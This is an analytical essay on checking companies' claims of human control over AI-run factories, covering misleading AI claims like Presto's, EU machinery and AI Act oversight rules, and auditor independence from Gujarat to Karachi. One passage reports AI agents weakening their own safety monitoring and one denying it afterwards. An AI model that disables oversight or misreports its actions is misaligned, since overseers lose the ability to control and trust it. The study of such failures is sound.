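Companies can also mislead outsiders with demonstrations. The SEC alleged that the truck maker Nikola published a video of a prototype that seemed to drive along a road but was actually rolling downhill, according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The survey also covers Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it completed 93 to 97 percent of purchases with AI. US authorities allege that the true rate was effectively zero and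 that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and had investors' own orders handled first, so that the app looked seamless to them. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are right, investors could not learn how the app handled ordinary purchases by placing orders themselves, because the company knew which orders were theirs.

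### A true figure with a misleading name

Presto Automation, an American company, sold a system that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95 percent. The SEC explains in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. With the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned customers' speech into text, and workers abroad, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order. With a later version, workers still entered about 70 percent of orders.

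Presto's executives knew this. One wrote in January 2023 that the company was quoting a rate above 95 percent "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". An outsider who checked the restaurants' records might have found them accurate, because restaurant staff did step in for fewer than one order in twenty.

A factory could produce a similar figure for human control. The supervisors in the invented plant see 400 of the AI's 3,000 changes in a shift. If they approve or reject all 400, the company can truthfully report that people decided 100 percent of the changes submitted for review, even though they decided only about 13 percent of all changes. A reader would need to know how the company calculated the percentage and who chose which changes to submit.

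### Companies that are wrong about their own systems

The operators at Milford Haven would have reported in good faith that the outlet valve was open, because their screens showed it open. AI adds a new source of such errors, because the software can misreport its own actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This happened in software work, not in a factory, but a factory manager who believed a similar denial could repeat it to a regulator in good faith.

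Companies that buy their AI from a supplier may also not understand it well enough to report on it accurately. Before Presto had its own technology, it used a supplier's and published the supplier's performance figures without independently checking them. The SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of what the system could do and how much human help it needed. Presto was still partly at fault, because its executives knew that people supported the system to some extent. Many factories will buy their planning software in the same way. Suppose a vendor's update lets a proposed change go ahead if nobody answers the approval request within five minutes. The factory's managers could keep giving an assurance that was true when they wrote it but no longer is.

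A duty to check what they report, with some penalty for companies that neglect it, would help prevent false reports about human control of factories. Heavier penalties for lying wouldn't prevent false reports that managers believe are true.

### What a false statement costs

American law has something close to such a duty. In August 2026, the SEC settled a case against GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million for a marketplace for AI products. The SEC alleged that the company and its founder had negligently misrepresented its revenue prospects, valuation and customer demand. It did not have to allege that anyone had deliberately lied. The founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000 plus interest (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). These payments come to only about 2 percent of the money raised.

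The amounts in other cases vary enormously:

- Nikola agreed to pay $125 million in 2021.
- Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 in March 2024 for saying that they used AI in ways they did not. Carrier Management (2024) quotes the SEC's then chair, Gary Gensler, who said that new technologies tend to bring false claims from those purporting to use them.
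- Presto paid no penalty at all. Ropes & Gray (2025), another law firm, writes that the SEC cited the company's financial condition and its cooperation.

Individuals can face harsher penalties than companies. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising firm that marketed AI software for detecting fraud, pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Quinn Emanuel. Investors also filed 16 class actions over AI-related statements in 2025, up from seven in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has pursued deceptive AI claims since September 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, finds that scrutiny has if anything intensified.

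Whether these penalties deter a company depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose a false assurance would earn a company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5 percent. The fine would have to exceed $200 million, more than even Nikola paid, to make lying unprofitable on average. Lawsuits, lost customers and the threat of prison all lower that figure, as does a higher chance of discovery. At 50 percent, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and Daihatsu's were found to be false because of a whistleblower. Penalties therefore make a self-report more credible when an outsider is likely to discover the truth or an insider is likely to reveal it.

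These cases also differ from a false claim of human control, because the companies the SEC pursued over AI had mostly exaggerated what their software did, while a factory making that claim would be understating it. Securities law could in principle cover both, but only if the statements matter to investors. The SEC would have to show that investors cared who approved the production schedule, and they might not, as long as the plant made money. Workers and foreign governments would care much more, but securities law wasn't written to protect them.

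### An assurance that could be proved false

The wording of an assurance makes a large difference to what anyone can do with it. The sentence that Леви used about Erlangen, "the final decision remains with a human", has no date, names nobody and doesn't specify which decisions it covers. It would be hard to think of a record that contradicted it. The company that runs the invented plant could write something like this instead:

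> Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, the planning software at this plant never added a product, added a customer, or raised a customer's orders by more than 500 units in any seven days without prior approval from the supervisor on duty. The log names the supervisor in each case. If nobody answered a request within 30 minutes, the software dropped it. Every Monday, supervisors counted the stock of 20 parts by hand, and their counts were always within 1 percent of the figures on their screens. On 9 February, staff used a switch that the software cannot operate to cut off its instructions to all 120 robots within 60 seconds. They then ran the plant for eight hours without the software. Annex A lists every production machine at the plant and every data connection into it. If we learn that any of this was wrong or is no longer true, we will publish a correction within five working days.

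An unapproved order for 600 units would prove the first paragraph false, even if it were split into smaller orders within the same week, because the limit applies to the weekly total. The stock counts are a limited test of the information claim and would miss a valve that the screen wrongly showed as open. The promise to publish corrections addresses the problem of assurances becoming out of date.

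If a company states that a human approves every order, few outsiders could check this remotely. But a supervisor who knew of one unapproved order would know the statement was false and could say so, and a regulator would know which log to ask for. Nobody can blow the whistle on a vaguer statement such as "the final decision remains with a human", because hardly anything would count as a breach.

A precise claim can still mislead. Presto's 95 percent figure did, because Presto had not told people what counted as an intervention. The company that runs the invented plant could set its limit at 500 units because no customer ever orders that many, and its promise would then restrict nothing. It should therefore also report how many changes exceeded the limits and how many of those the supervisors refused. If no changes exceeded the limits, readers learn that the limits are too high or that the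 supervisors had nothing to decide.

Companies have a reason to avoid such wording. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics" when they make claims about AI, and a nervous company may respond by removing the metrics. American courts often treat vague corporate optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on, so a vague assurance is usually safer to publish. Few companies are likely to publish the longer version unless customers, insurers or regulators insist on it. A large customer could write it into a supply contract and, if it proved false, sue for breach without having to show intent to deceive.

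### Where a company's own word is good enough

The first argument for relying on self-reports is that they cost less than outside review. If the hypothetical plant runs three shifts a day all year, its AI makes about 3.3 million changes. An outside reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 547,500 hours, the work of about 300 full-time people. Reviewing only the 438,000 changes that go to supervisors would still take about 40 full-time reviewers. The company already has the log and could summarize it at almost no cost.

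The company also knows its plant better than a visitor does. Its engineers know which sensor drifts in hot weather and which approval step people tend to skip. Presto's executives understood their product more accurately than any investor, and an honest statement of what they knew would have been the best source available.

Reporting only summary figures also helps protect trade secrets. A production schedule reveals who the customers are, how much they buy and when, and a competitor might learn how to copy the product from the machine settings. A company can report that 212 changes exceeded its limits last quarter, and that supervisors refused nine, without giving any of this away. That is an advantage over letting strangers read the log, but it wouldn't justify refusing to let anyone read it in confidence.

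The arguments for relying on self-reports are strongest where the company itself would suffer from being wrong. A plant that loses money whenever its planner misjudges a delivery date has a strong reason to watch the planner closely, and its owner has little to gain from misreporting how often the planner is wrong. Self-reports are also good enough when mistakes are easy to reverse, or when outsiders can check a few entries that the company could not predict. Such checks leave nearly all the work to the company. If 2 percent of the entries in a log are false, an inspector who picks 100 at random and can establish whether each is true has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

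This kind of sampling can check only what the company has recorded. An inspector could confirm every entry in Annex A without learning anything about a machine that isn't listed there.

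## What certification of a machine shows

A company can point to the approvals on its machines as evidence beyond its own word. In the European Union, a finished machine needs a CE mark, with which its manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements. From 20 January 2027, those requirements come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements, can produce good evidence that people can stop the machine before it hurts somebody, but very little evidence about who decides what it makes.

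### How a robot cell gets its CE mark

Suppose the invented plant adds a cell in which a robot arm fits legs to robot bodies. Instead of a fence, the cell has cameras pointed at the floor around the arm. Machine-learning software detects people in the images and slows or stops the arm when someone comes close.

A robot arm on its own is usually "partly completed machinery", because it can't do a particular job until it has a gripper, a program and safeguards. The firm that puts the robot cell together therefore has to take on the legal role of manufacturer. If a plant builds a cell for its own use, the plant is the manufacturer and, according to the preamble to the EU regulation, must meet the same duties before it starts using the cell. A robot maker that ran a European production line with its own humanoids could end up approving machines it had designed, built and put to work itself.

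The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which describes how people will use the cell and how they might predictably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. For this cell, the hazards might include a worker crouching behind a trolley, or low sun shining into a camera. The assessment also has to cover any software updates the manufacturer already foresees, and any foreseeable hazards from software designed to keep changing its own behaviour. The manufacturer then has to design hazards out where it can, add protective devices where it can't, and warn users about the remaining risks.

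Most manufacturers design to published standards. A machine built to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. For industrial robots, the main international standard is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition, the first since 2011, covers robots in one part and finished cells in the other. A tester might measure how far the arm travels after a stop signal and how hard it presses on contact, or check whether a person can reach around a guard. Functional safety standards, such as ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, cover the parts of the control system that protect people. They grade each safety function by how rarely it should fail dangerously, so an assessor looks at the wiring, component reliability, and whether a second circuit can still stop the machine if the first fails.

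These methods work better for a light curtain than for the camera system. A light curtain usually fails because a part has broken, and engineers have long experience of how often parts break. The camera system could miss a crouching worker even when every component was working, because its training pictures contained too few people in that position. Estimating how often this happens requires testing the software on many pictures taken in conditions like those on the plant's floor, and the estimate holds only while conditions stay similar.

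The manufacturer collects its evidence in a technical file, which includes the risk assessment, drawings, test results and instructions. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety, the file also describes, where appropriate, what the system can and can't do and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. The file is probably the best place to learn when the camera system fails, but the manufacturer has to show it only to authorities and to any outside body that assesses the machine, not to customers or workers.

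### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Two lists in the regulation's first annex determine whether a manufacturer may assess its own machine. Most kinds of machine are on neither list, so the manufacturer alone assesses them. The European Union reasons that the manufacturer is "best placed to carry out the conformity assessment procedure" because it knows the design and production process in detail.

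One of the lists, Part B, includes many hand-fed saws and presses, and devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they follow EU-listed standards, or equivalent EU specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the work, must assess them.

Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body. Two of the list's six categories concern AI: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. In the second case, the notified body must assess only the built-in system. For the robot cell, that would mean the camera software but not the arm, the gripper or the layout. The European Union puts a risky category in Part A if, for example, suitable standards are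 lacking or methods for assessing its risks are still uncertain. Both reasons seem to fit AI that detects people.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A maker could train its camera software once, freeze it, sell every customer the same version, and argue that nothing in it evolves. If the authorities agreed, the system might count as an ordinary device for detecting people, which the maker could assess itself if it followed suitable standards. But freezing the software doesn't make it less likely to overlook a worker in an unusual position. An outsider can at least tell whether a notified body took part, because its identification number would follow the CE mark.

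For a product made in series, the notified body can read the technical file, test a sample and issue a certificate that lasts up to five years. The manufacturer must then make sure that every unit matches the sample. For a one-off cell, the body can verify the cell itself. In a third route, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. If neither the product nor the accepted state of the art has changed, the body renews a certificate without repeating the tests.

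The notified body also writes an evaluation report, but it generally needs the manufacturer's agreement to release the contents. The plant's customers could therefore learn that the camera system had passed without learning how many people it missed in the tests.

Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", even if a notified body took part. The mark is therefore a company's statement about its own product, backed by legal penalties and, for a minority of products, an outside examination.

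### What the machine has to record

The European Union sets extra rules for machines whose behaviour or logic can evolve. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, including while the machine is learning.

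Every machine also has to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence when anyone changes its software, with or without permission. An inspector could compare the version on the robot cell with the one in the technical file, probably within minutes. The regulation sets these periods for keeping records:

| Record | Minimum period | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after the machine enters the market or service | Five years after the upload | A competent national authority that gives its reasons |
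| Data on the safety decisions of software in machines that can evolve | One year after collection | A competent national authority that gives its reasons |
| Technical file | Ten years after the machine enters the market or service | National authorities; for safety source code, only if they need it to check compliance and give their reasons |
| Notified body's copy of the certificate and technical file | Five years after the certificate expires | The European Commission and member states, which may request copies |

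The two logs exist "exclusively" to show authorities that the machine meets the safety requirements. The regulation doesn't give unions, insurers or injured workers the right to see them, although a court or another law might. Under the one-year limit, if the arm struck a worker in March 2028 and the authority first asked for the data in April 2029, the plant could lawfully have deleted it. The first year's data might also be gone by the third year, so no one could count on comparing how often the cameras missed people in each.

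Machines put on the market before 20 January 2027 remain under the old directive, so many plants will keep using equipment that doesn't have to produce these logs. Even on a new cell, the logs cover only safety. They might show why the arm slowed down at 2:14 a.m., but not why the cell fitted 300 pairs of legs that night or who approved the order. The plant's AI planner could make its 3,000 changes in a shift without adding an entry to the logs.

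### The supervisor of autonomous vehicles

The regulation comes closest to a rule on human control in its section on autonomous mobile machinery, which would include driverless vehicles that carry parts around a factory. Where relevant, these machines need a supervisory function that lets a person watch them remotely. It must show the supervisor completely and accurately how each machine is operating and moving, and alert them when something dangerous or unforeseen requires intervention. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see the working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

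An outside tester could check the claims about information and stopping against these rules, one vehicle at a time. But the European Union defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. The rules also set no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. The invented plant could put every vehicle it owns under one supervisor, who might be on the phone when the alert came. The supervisor also has no say in what the vehicles carry or for whom.

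Watching machines is hard, as Bainbridge argued, and the regulation addresses this. Its ergonomic principles require designers to take account of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". But this duty falls on the manufacturer, which doesn't decide how many people the plant puts on the night shift.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU has a broader rule on human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

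- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 therefore covers much of the information and stop claims. It covers less of the authority claim, because it requires that people be able to override the system but doesn't require a named person to decide anything. A system could fully comply even if its supervisor approved every request without reading it. The article also doesn't require staff to be able to run the plant without the AI.

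Article 14 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply to most production planners. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a machine is high-risk. AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A planner that only decides which orders run first would therefore fall outside the definition, as would software that only checks whether circuit boards are good enough to sell. A planner that sent heavy vehicles through areas where people work might still count, even if its provider called it a scheduling tool.

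A planner could also become high-risk because of how it assigns work. The AI Act separately lists AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits, and the rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027. If the planner at the invented plant gave the hardest jobs to whoever had worked fastest the week before, it could come under Article 14, which requires human oversight. If the plant then replaced those workers with robots, this reason for requiring oversight would disappear, although the planner would control more of the plant than before.

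### The dispute over assessing machines twice

The camera system in the robot cell is a safety component, so the AI Act could have applied to it alongside the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer might have needed one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. Manufacturers lobbied for a single procedure. They had a reasonable case, since a second assessment could cost a lot without reducing the risk of the arm hitting someone. Most machinery companies would also struggle to pay for one, because about 98 percent of them are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union. The standards meant to help companies comply with the AI Act were running late as well.

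The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. According to the legal text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these must reflect the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, as well as its main technical requirements, which include Article 14. Until the EU has suitable machinery standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

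In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the safeguards over. It says standards can't fill the gap because they "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record to show the driver or a safety representative what went wrong.

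The same European Union amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to 2 August 2028 as well, so the move is not the main cause of the two-year limbo that the ETUC also complains of. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027, so workers lose about a year to the postponement. The move adds a risk that the Commission will miss its deadline or write weaker rules, since the AI Act's own requirements would not then apply instead.

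The forklift example is partly right. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require new machines with evolving software to keep a year of data on safety decisions, so a record might well exist. But the safety representative would have no right under the regulation to see it.

The ETUC could have made a stronger objection about staffing. Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over, and it no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machines. This may be because machinery law mainly regulates manufacturers, not the factories that use their products. Unless other EU or national rules fill the gap,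 a factory could buy a robot cell designed for human oversight and have no specific duty to assign someone competent to oversee its AI.

### What an approved machine may still do

If the robot cell has passed and carries its CE mark, that is good evidence for part of the stop claim. The European Union requires that the stop control take priority over the start controls, that the emergency stop work in every operating mode, and that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given the command. An engineer can test each requirement by pressing a button.

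Approval can also cover more than a single cell. If several machines work together under common control, they can count as one machine under the regulation, and the manufacturer has to assess how they affect one another. Their stop controls must also be able to halt linked equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. But none of these rules would prevent the planner from moving a halted cell's work to another cell that was safe to run.

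The regulation also lets a machine in automatic mode start, restart or change its operating conditions without human intervention, as long as this doesn't create a hazard. An approved machine therefore doesn't have to wait for a person's decision, so approval can't support the authority claim.

Later changes need a new assessment only if they count as a "substantial modification". The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery.

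If the plant's engineers made the arm faster and had to add a new protective device linked to its safety controls, they would probably have to assess the cell again. They probably wouldn't have to if they connected the arm to a new AI planner that sent it different orders without changing its speed. For a product with a notified body's certificate, the manufacturer also has to report changes that may affect compliance and get them approved. A manufacturer that updated the camera software every month could release 60 versions during a five-year certificate, and it would normally judge for itself which of them needed reporting.

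The regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", which limits what a foreign government can learn from approval. If the cell can safely fit legs to household robots, it can probably fit the same legs to military ones without losing its approval. The regulation does not cover machinery specially designed for military purposes.

### Workplace inspection in the United States

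In the United States, no federal agency approves a robot cell before a factory starts using it. Federal law instead requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty. For robots, OSHA has relied largely on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their power before repairs.

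An OSHA inspector sees the cell where people use it and can ask who trained the staff and whether anyone has disabled a sensor, while a European notified body may have examined only a sample in a laboratory. European countries also inspect workplaces, so their factories can face both kinds of check. An American factory may have had no outside check before its first accident.

At sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, OSHA requires employers to review most changes to equipment and procedures before making them, and to train the affected workers. Most robot factories probably don't hold enough of these chemicals for the rule to apply, and its purpose is to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, not to establish who directs production. But a similar rule for robot factories could require a review whenever a company gave its AI planner new permissions.

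### China's work on industrial AI agents

China is also developing standards for AI agents themselves, which come closer to the planning layer. In June 2026 it released seven national standards for connecting agents. Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*, reports that they cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use external tools. If a factory's agents had reliable identities, an inspector could trace a schedule change to the agent that made it, but would still need another record to show whether a person had approved the change.

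According to China's industry ministry, agents covered more than 70 percent of business scenarios in the country's "pioneer-level" smart factories by the end of 2025, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports. An agent could "cover" purchasing by drafting orders for a person to sign, so the figure doesn't mean that agents make 70 percent of the decisions.

Reliability is an official concern too. A policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for models that meet industry's needs for real-time operation, reliability, safety and security. A forum at a conference in Beijing focused on how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026). The Internet Society of China and the World Data Organization hosted the conference from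 1 to 3 December 2026.

An agent can be reliable without being under human control. In a March 2026 report on industrial AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, envisages widespread dark factories that need almost no human intervention. It hopes that within three to five years, industry will combine AI models, digital twins and agents that carry out complex decisions autonomously. A reliability test for such a factory might measure how often the agent produces a workable schedule, and an agent that never consulted anyone could get a perfect score. To test whether people have authority over the agent, an assessor could give it an order above its approval limit, leave its request for approval unanswered, and see whether it still waits when waiting means missing the delivery date.

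## Who inspects, who pays them and what they may see

In most industries, the company being tested chooses and pays the tester. An auditor, an outside person or firm that checks a company against a set of rules, usually works under a contract with that company. So do the notified bodies that assess machines in the EU.

Suppose the invented plant pays an audit firm $50,000 a year to report on its five claims. If the auditor reports that the planner raised orders without approval, the plant can hire another firm next year, and other factories may hear that this auditor is strict. A lenient auditor keeps the client and may attract more, without anyone offering a bribe. The auditor can also save money by skipping work, such as checking the log, because a client that only wants a clean report won't complain.

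The conflict gets worse when the auditor sells the client other services. According to an article in Communications of the ACM on auditing AI, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The United States then set up a body to oversee auditors and restricted what else they could sell to their clients, but companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

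### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters how inspectors are hired and paid comes from pollution audits in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to change how auditors were hired, paid and checked.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules included many of the safeguards that people propose for weak audits. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

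Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

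- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
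- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at plants in the old system to compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just under the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
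| Repeat dust readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the dust limit, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors seem to have picked numbers just under the limit, which made plants look legal but not suspiciously clean.

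Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Qualification requirements alone would probably not have achieved it either, because the old system already had them.

The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the cut at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly against plants far above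 the limit. Plants slightly over it had less reason to clean up when auditors began reporting accurately. Accurate audits of automated factories would likewise change little if no regulator, customer or insurer acted on them.

The experiment ran for only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though auditors' readings rose noticeably when pay began to depend on accuracy. Around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system.

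Cost was a minor obstacle. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom.

A similar system could work for some claims about human control. A second inspector could recount the hypothetical plant's stock, repeat its emergency stop, or check the same 100 log entries. If 20 percent of plants were rechecked, an auditor who fabricated a result at one plant would have an 80 percent chance of escaping detection, but one who did so at 15 plants would escape at all of them only about 3.5 percent of the time. Rechecking works less well for claims about a supervisor's attention. If an auditor reports that a supervisor understood the orders she approved on 3 March,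 a second inspector can't measure that understanding again two weeks later.

### The factory fire in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety.

*Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that has campaigned for the victims, cites a Pakistani federal report on the fire. According to that report, the factory had no fire alarms, two second-floor exits were permanently locked, and bars covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

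The Italian company RINA issued the certificate without visiting the factory. It relied on a local subcontractor, RI&CA, which the body that accredits SA8000 certifiers had not accredited. Pakistan Today's *Safety Last* reports that RI&CA inspected the factory between 25 June and 5 July. It also describes a government subsidy of up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection. The government paid the full subsidy only if the factory passed.

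RI&CA's inspectors could walk around the building, so they could have tried the doors and looked for alarms. Other evidence was harder to get. Survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about their working conditions. Another worker, whose testimony Clean Clothes Campaign published, said the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. RINA, which saw what its subcontractor sent, stood by the audit. It later said that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans, but photographs could not show whether the exits opened.

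Police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the factory when it caught fire, but the factory had registered only 268 with the social security office. An auditor who chose people to interview from that register would have missed most of the workforce. Similarly, an auditor who relies on a factory's own list of its AI systems risks missing any that the factory left off.

KiK, the German discount retailer that bought most of the factory's output, says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety problems were left. KiK says it then placed its orders in good faith.

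A bad audit can therefore do more harm than no audit, especially where outsiders trust the auditor. The Clean Clothes Campaign argues in *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* that certification left neither the owners nor KiK with any incentive to make the factory safer. That probably goes too far, because the owners would still have lost their factory in a fire. But a buyer who might have sent an engineer could rely on the certificate instead. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator thought the audits were useless and hardly read them, so they wasted money but misled few people.

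The courts have not held the auditor responsible. In September 2020, an antiterrorism court in Karachi treated the fire as arson and sentenced two former workers of a political party, the MQM, to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison. It did not sentence the owners. Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted the two men in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). Express News reported that by 7 October the court had also dismissed the government's request to review the acquittals. The locked exits and missing alarms would have been just as deadly whatever started the fire.

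Attempts to hold KiK liable in Germany and RINA liable in Italy also failed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*. Survivors' groups and their allies then filed a complaint under the OECD guidelines for multinational companies, which an Italian government office handled. RINA denied any liability and refused to sign the agreement that came out of mediation. The office could only recommend that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" to the families, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy NCP recommends auditor RINA make a humanitarian gesture to families*. ECCHR, a legal group that worked with the families, wrote in 2016 in *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* that certificates create a lot of trust but carry "almost no legal risk" for those who issue them, and the later cases support this.

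### The dam at Brumadinho

The auditors of a Brazilian dam had much better information. The dam, near Brumadinho, held mining waste and belonged to the company Vale. The Brazilian arm of the German firm TÜV SÜD declared it stable. Four months later, on 25 January 2019, it collapsed and killed about 270 people.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the dam's safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. Experts had recommended at least 1.3 for the kind of failure that worried them most. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 but signed anyway, and one of its engineers later told police that he had felt pressure from Vale to do so.

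In January 2020, prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, but the case later had to start again in the federal courts. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility. Vale agreed in 2021 to a settlement of about $7 billion with the state of Minas Gerais. In the United States, the SEC accused Vale of manipulating dam safety audits. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023, so no American court ruled on whether the accusation was true.

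RINA might have refused the Karachi certificate if it had sent its own people and they had tried the doors. More access would probably have made less difference at Brumadinho, because the auditors already had a safety figure that was too low to certify the dam. An auditor of an automated factory needs both access and the freedom to report bad news, and a company can give complete access without making the auditor independent.

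### Four kinds of access

At an automated plant, an auditor might get four kinds of access, each more intrusive than the last:

- **Documents.** The auditor reads the approval policy, training records and network plans. These describe how the plant should work, and the company chooses which ones to hand over.
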